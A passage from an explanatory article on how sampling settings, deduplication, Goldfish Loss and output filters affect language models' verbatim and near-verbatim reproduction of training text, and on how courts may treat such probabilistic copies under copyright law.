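Borec and colleagues describe a ramp-up point, where a few more copies of a text in the training data steeply increase memorisation, and a saturation point, where the model already reproduces nearly everything and further copies add little. Around the ramp-up point, the smaller model reproduced 1.8% of files with 12 copies, 4.1% with 13 and 9% with 14. Widening the nucleus reduces reproduction most around this point.

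The choice of nucleus size matters less near saturation because fewer tokens fit in the nucleus as the right token becomes more probable. Borec and colleagues plotted the token probabilities for four texts that occurred 1, 5, 15 and 25 times, and the probabilities rose with the number of copies. Around the ramp-up point, many of the right tokens presumably have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, so a nucleus of 0.8 includes other tokens that a nucleus of 0.2 excludes. Near saturation, most of the right tokens have probabilities above 0.8, so both settings leave only one candidate.

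"Unreasonable ineffectiveness" is a little too strong, since nucleus sampling nearly halved copying at 20 repetitions. The experiment also left out the most common values of p, 0.9 and 0.95. A token with a probability of 0.85 is always chosen at p = 0.8 but not at p = 0.9, so the usual settings would probably have prevented more copies than the table suggests. Without a run of pure sampling, it is unclear how much of the remaining copying came from the cut-off and how much from the high probability the model gave to the copied text.

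The models were small. The researchers trained only the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, because previous work had found these most prone to memorising. They do not know whether the results would hold if they trained the whole model. The copy counts don't carry over to ordinary training, because twenty-five copies make up a far larger share of a few gigabytes of text than of hundreds of billions of tokens.

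### The near-copies that remain

When a sampled token breaks the match, the output may still be very close to the original. Borec and colleagues compared the continuations that had failed the exact test with the original text using BLEU, which measures shared phrases and gives a perfect match a score of 1. At p = 0.8, the smaller model scored 0.00 on files that occurred once in the training data, 0.27 on files with 10 copies and 0.71 on files with 30. The larger model scored 0.67 on files with 30 copies. Borec and colleagues call this near-copying "soft memorization" and suggest that the models switch between recalled and new tokens.

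Changing p made little difference to these scores at 10 copies and lowered them somewhat at 30. The scores are hard to compare across values of p because each covers only the outputs that failed at that setting, and different files fail at each setting. The comparison between one copy and thirty is much more reliable.

In the 50-token example, sampling can prevent an exact copy and still reproduce nearly all of the passage. If the model returns to the passage after each wrong token, as models often do when the change is a comma or a synonym, pure sampling copies the passage exactly in only 8% of attempts but gets at most five tokens wrong in 96%. At a temperature of 1.5, exact copies fall to 0.1% of attempts, but 41% still have at most five wrong tokens. The assumption makes these near-copy rates too high, because some wrong tokens lead the text away from the passage for good.

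*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that Llama 2 70B could never reproduce one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly under top-k sampling, but had an 86% chance of producing it with at most five edits. Counting near-copies raised the chance of reproduction by at least 10 percentage points for 12.7% of the book's passages. Among the passages that only the largest Llama 2 model could reproduce, exact copies typically accounted for 12.9% of the total probability of exact and near copies. Testing only for exact matches therefore overstates how well sampling prevents reproduction.

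### Larger models at ordinary settings

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (June 2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested three base models at typical sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus of 0.95. The models were OLMo 3 32B; Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text; and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents and drew ten continuations for each document.

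The next 50 tokens matched the document exactly in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of these matches came from duplicated documents. For passages with 10 or more copies in the training data, Comma and DFM Decoder produced the true continuation about 45% to 48% of the time. As in the GPT-Neo experiment, sampling did little to prevent reproduction of text that was repeated often enough in the training data.

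Checking only for the expected continuation also misses most of the copying. Barmina and colleagues searched the whole training collection and found that 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs matched some document for at least 50 tokens. Over ten attempts, 21% to 36% of prompts produced at least one such output.

The prompt made more difference than these figures suggest. When the models continued everyday sentences that did not occur in their training data, fewer than 1% of outputs contained such a match. Without any prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained one, mostly coding exercises and other code. Barmina and colleagues used only one sampling setting, so their results don't show how much more greedy decoding would have copied. They do show that larger models can still produce long copies with a nucleus of 0.95, which is wider than any Borec and colleagues tried, though the low temperature will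 have made it narrower in effect.

The decoding method makes no difference to exact copying if the model has not memorised any text. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with Goldfish Loss, a method designed to prevent memorisation. The method leaves some tokens out of what the model learns to predict. It chooses each one by a fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage recurs and the model is never trained to predict the full passage.

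To test memorisation, the developers placed texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the 70B model 500 tokens of each text and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. Their score measures how much of the original appears in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Texts that were not in the training data scored 0.178 under greedy decoding and 0.175 under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Texts that appeared 128 times scored 0.188 and 0.180.

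Testing both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling was useful because the greedy outputs looped. Looping text shares little with any book, so a low score could have been due to bad output rather than successful prevention. Nucleus sampling produced varied text, with nearly as many distinct tokens as the originals, and still reproduced nothing from the books.

The effect of temperature on word-for-word reproduction has been studied less than the effect of nucleus size. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) provides some evidence from diffusion language models, which start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. A higher temperature only slightly reduced the number of email addresses that researchers could recover from a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned. It is unclear whether this would hold for ordinary models, which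 can only write from left to right.

### The cost of a high temperature

A temperature of 1.5 reduces the chance of copying the example passage from 8% to 0.1%. But because temperature acts on every step of every text, it also makes improbable tokens more common in text that copies nothing.

High temperatures considerably reduce how often models solve problems. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning problems at up to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 attempts per question at each temperature. In one set of results, Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on 40.8% of single attempts at a temperature of 0.9, 21.4% at 1.5 and 0.7% at 2.0. The chance of solving a given question nearly always either fell steadily from a temperature of 0 or rose to a single peak and then fell towards zero, and no model kept improving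 as the temperature rose.

Raising the temperature does least to prevent copying of the passages a model has memorised most strongly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 at a temperature of 1, and a single rival the rest, it still reproduces a 50-token passage word for word 61% of the time at a temperature of 1.5. The figure is 21% at 2.0, a temperature at which Mistral could solve almost no problems. Smaller increases harm performance less but also prevent less copying, and Pythia still copied 375 tokens in a row at a temperature of 1.1.

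Adding randomness to reduce copying doesn't reliably produce the variety of human writing either. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes precision, the share of generated text that is plausible, from recall, the share of the real range of texts that the model can produce. Lowering the temperature generally raised precision and always reduced recall. Raising it had a limited or negative effect on recall, and on an artificial multiplication task recall rose at first and then dropped to zero. Recall can fall because too much randomness makes the model write nonsense, which adds nothing to the range of human texts it covers.

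### Removing duplicates and filtering the output

Two other remedies target only the copied passages. Developers can remove duplicates before training, which prevents much of the memorisation, or they can check the output against the training data and block exact matches. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and models seldom memorise texts that occur only a few times. Removing duplicates therefore deals with the passages most at risk, without lowering the quality of the model's writing. Blocking matches catches exact copies that the model still produces, but it lets near-copies through. A filter that blocks any run of 50 matching tokens would pass a copy with one token changed in every 50, although 98% of the text would be the same. Borec and colleagues cite a warning by Ippolito and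 other researchers that preventing only verbatim output gives "a false sense of privacy".

Removing duplicates has a similar weakness, because many copies are not identical. The same poem may have different line breaks on two websites. Such differences defeated Goldfish Loss in a few cases, because a moved line break changes which tokens the method leaves out, and the model can then learn the tokens left out of one version from the other. *Apertus* tested 10,672 Gutenberg passages, and the model reproduced 22 of them largely intact. All 22 were from famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which occur in many versions on the web.

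How many copies of a text it takes for a model to memorise it is uncertain. Nik Khah tried to guess from a model's loss whether a sentence from a novel had been in its training data. For a model with a billion parameters, the guesses were only slightly better than chance whether the sentence had occurred once or several hundred times, but much better for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. Barmina and colleagues, however, found that 6.6% of the outputs Comma generated without a prompt contained a passage of 50 tokens or more that occurred only once in its training data. The two results may be compatible, because the training data may also contain many slightly different copies of such a passage.

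Filters also work only where the developer controls the whole system, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter and choose the decoding method. The survey cites research in which tuning the temperature, top-k and nucleus settings sometimes doubled the amount of training data extracted. Raising the temperature in a chat product therefore gives no protection once the weights are public, but removing duplicates from the training data still does.

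### How the law may treat a copy that appears only sometimes

These probabilities also matter in copyright law. If a user receives a copied chapter, a court can compare it with the original. It is harder to say whether the model itself contains a copy when the chapter appears in one output out of a thousand. Cooper and colleagues point out that the legal question is therefore how often a model produces a text, as well as whether it can.

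Courts have begun to disagree about whether a generative model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. That year, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its training images. US courts had not decided the question when *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, appeared in 2026. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the US lawsuits.

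Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily a model reproduces a work. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the first *Harry Potter* novel on every run, so a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. The model also trained on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but thousands of attempts produced no significant part of the book, so there is probably no copy in the legal sense. Other works appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, each with a different result. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model holds the ingredients of such a work but no copy of it. If one infringing output in a thousand counted as stored in the model, they argue, the other 999 would too, and a model would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

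Sampling can allow a great many outputs and still make an infringing text far more likely than any of the others. The infringing text may have a probability of one in a thousand, for example, while each other output has a probability of one in a hundred million.

The argument also depends on the decoding method. A passage that sampling produces once in a thousand attempts may still be the most probable continuation of its prompt, in which case beam search will often find it on the first attempt. Lemley and Cooper treat such passages as reliably retrievable, so a court that followed them could find that a copy exists even if the developer's own product, which samples, almost never produced it. They suggest that developers might then argue that a copy users can't practically reach is too trivial to infringe, or that it is fair use. The first argument would be harder to make for an open-weight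 model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run beam search.
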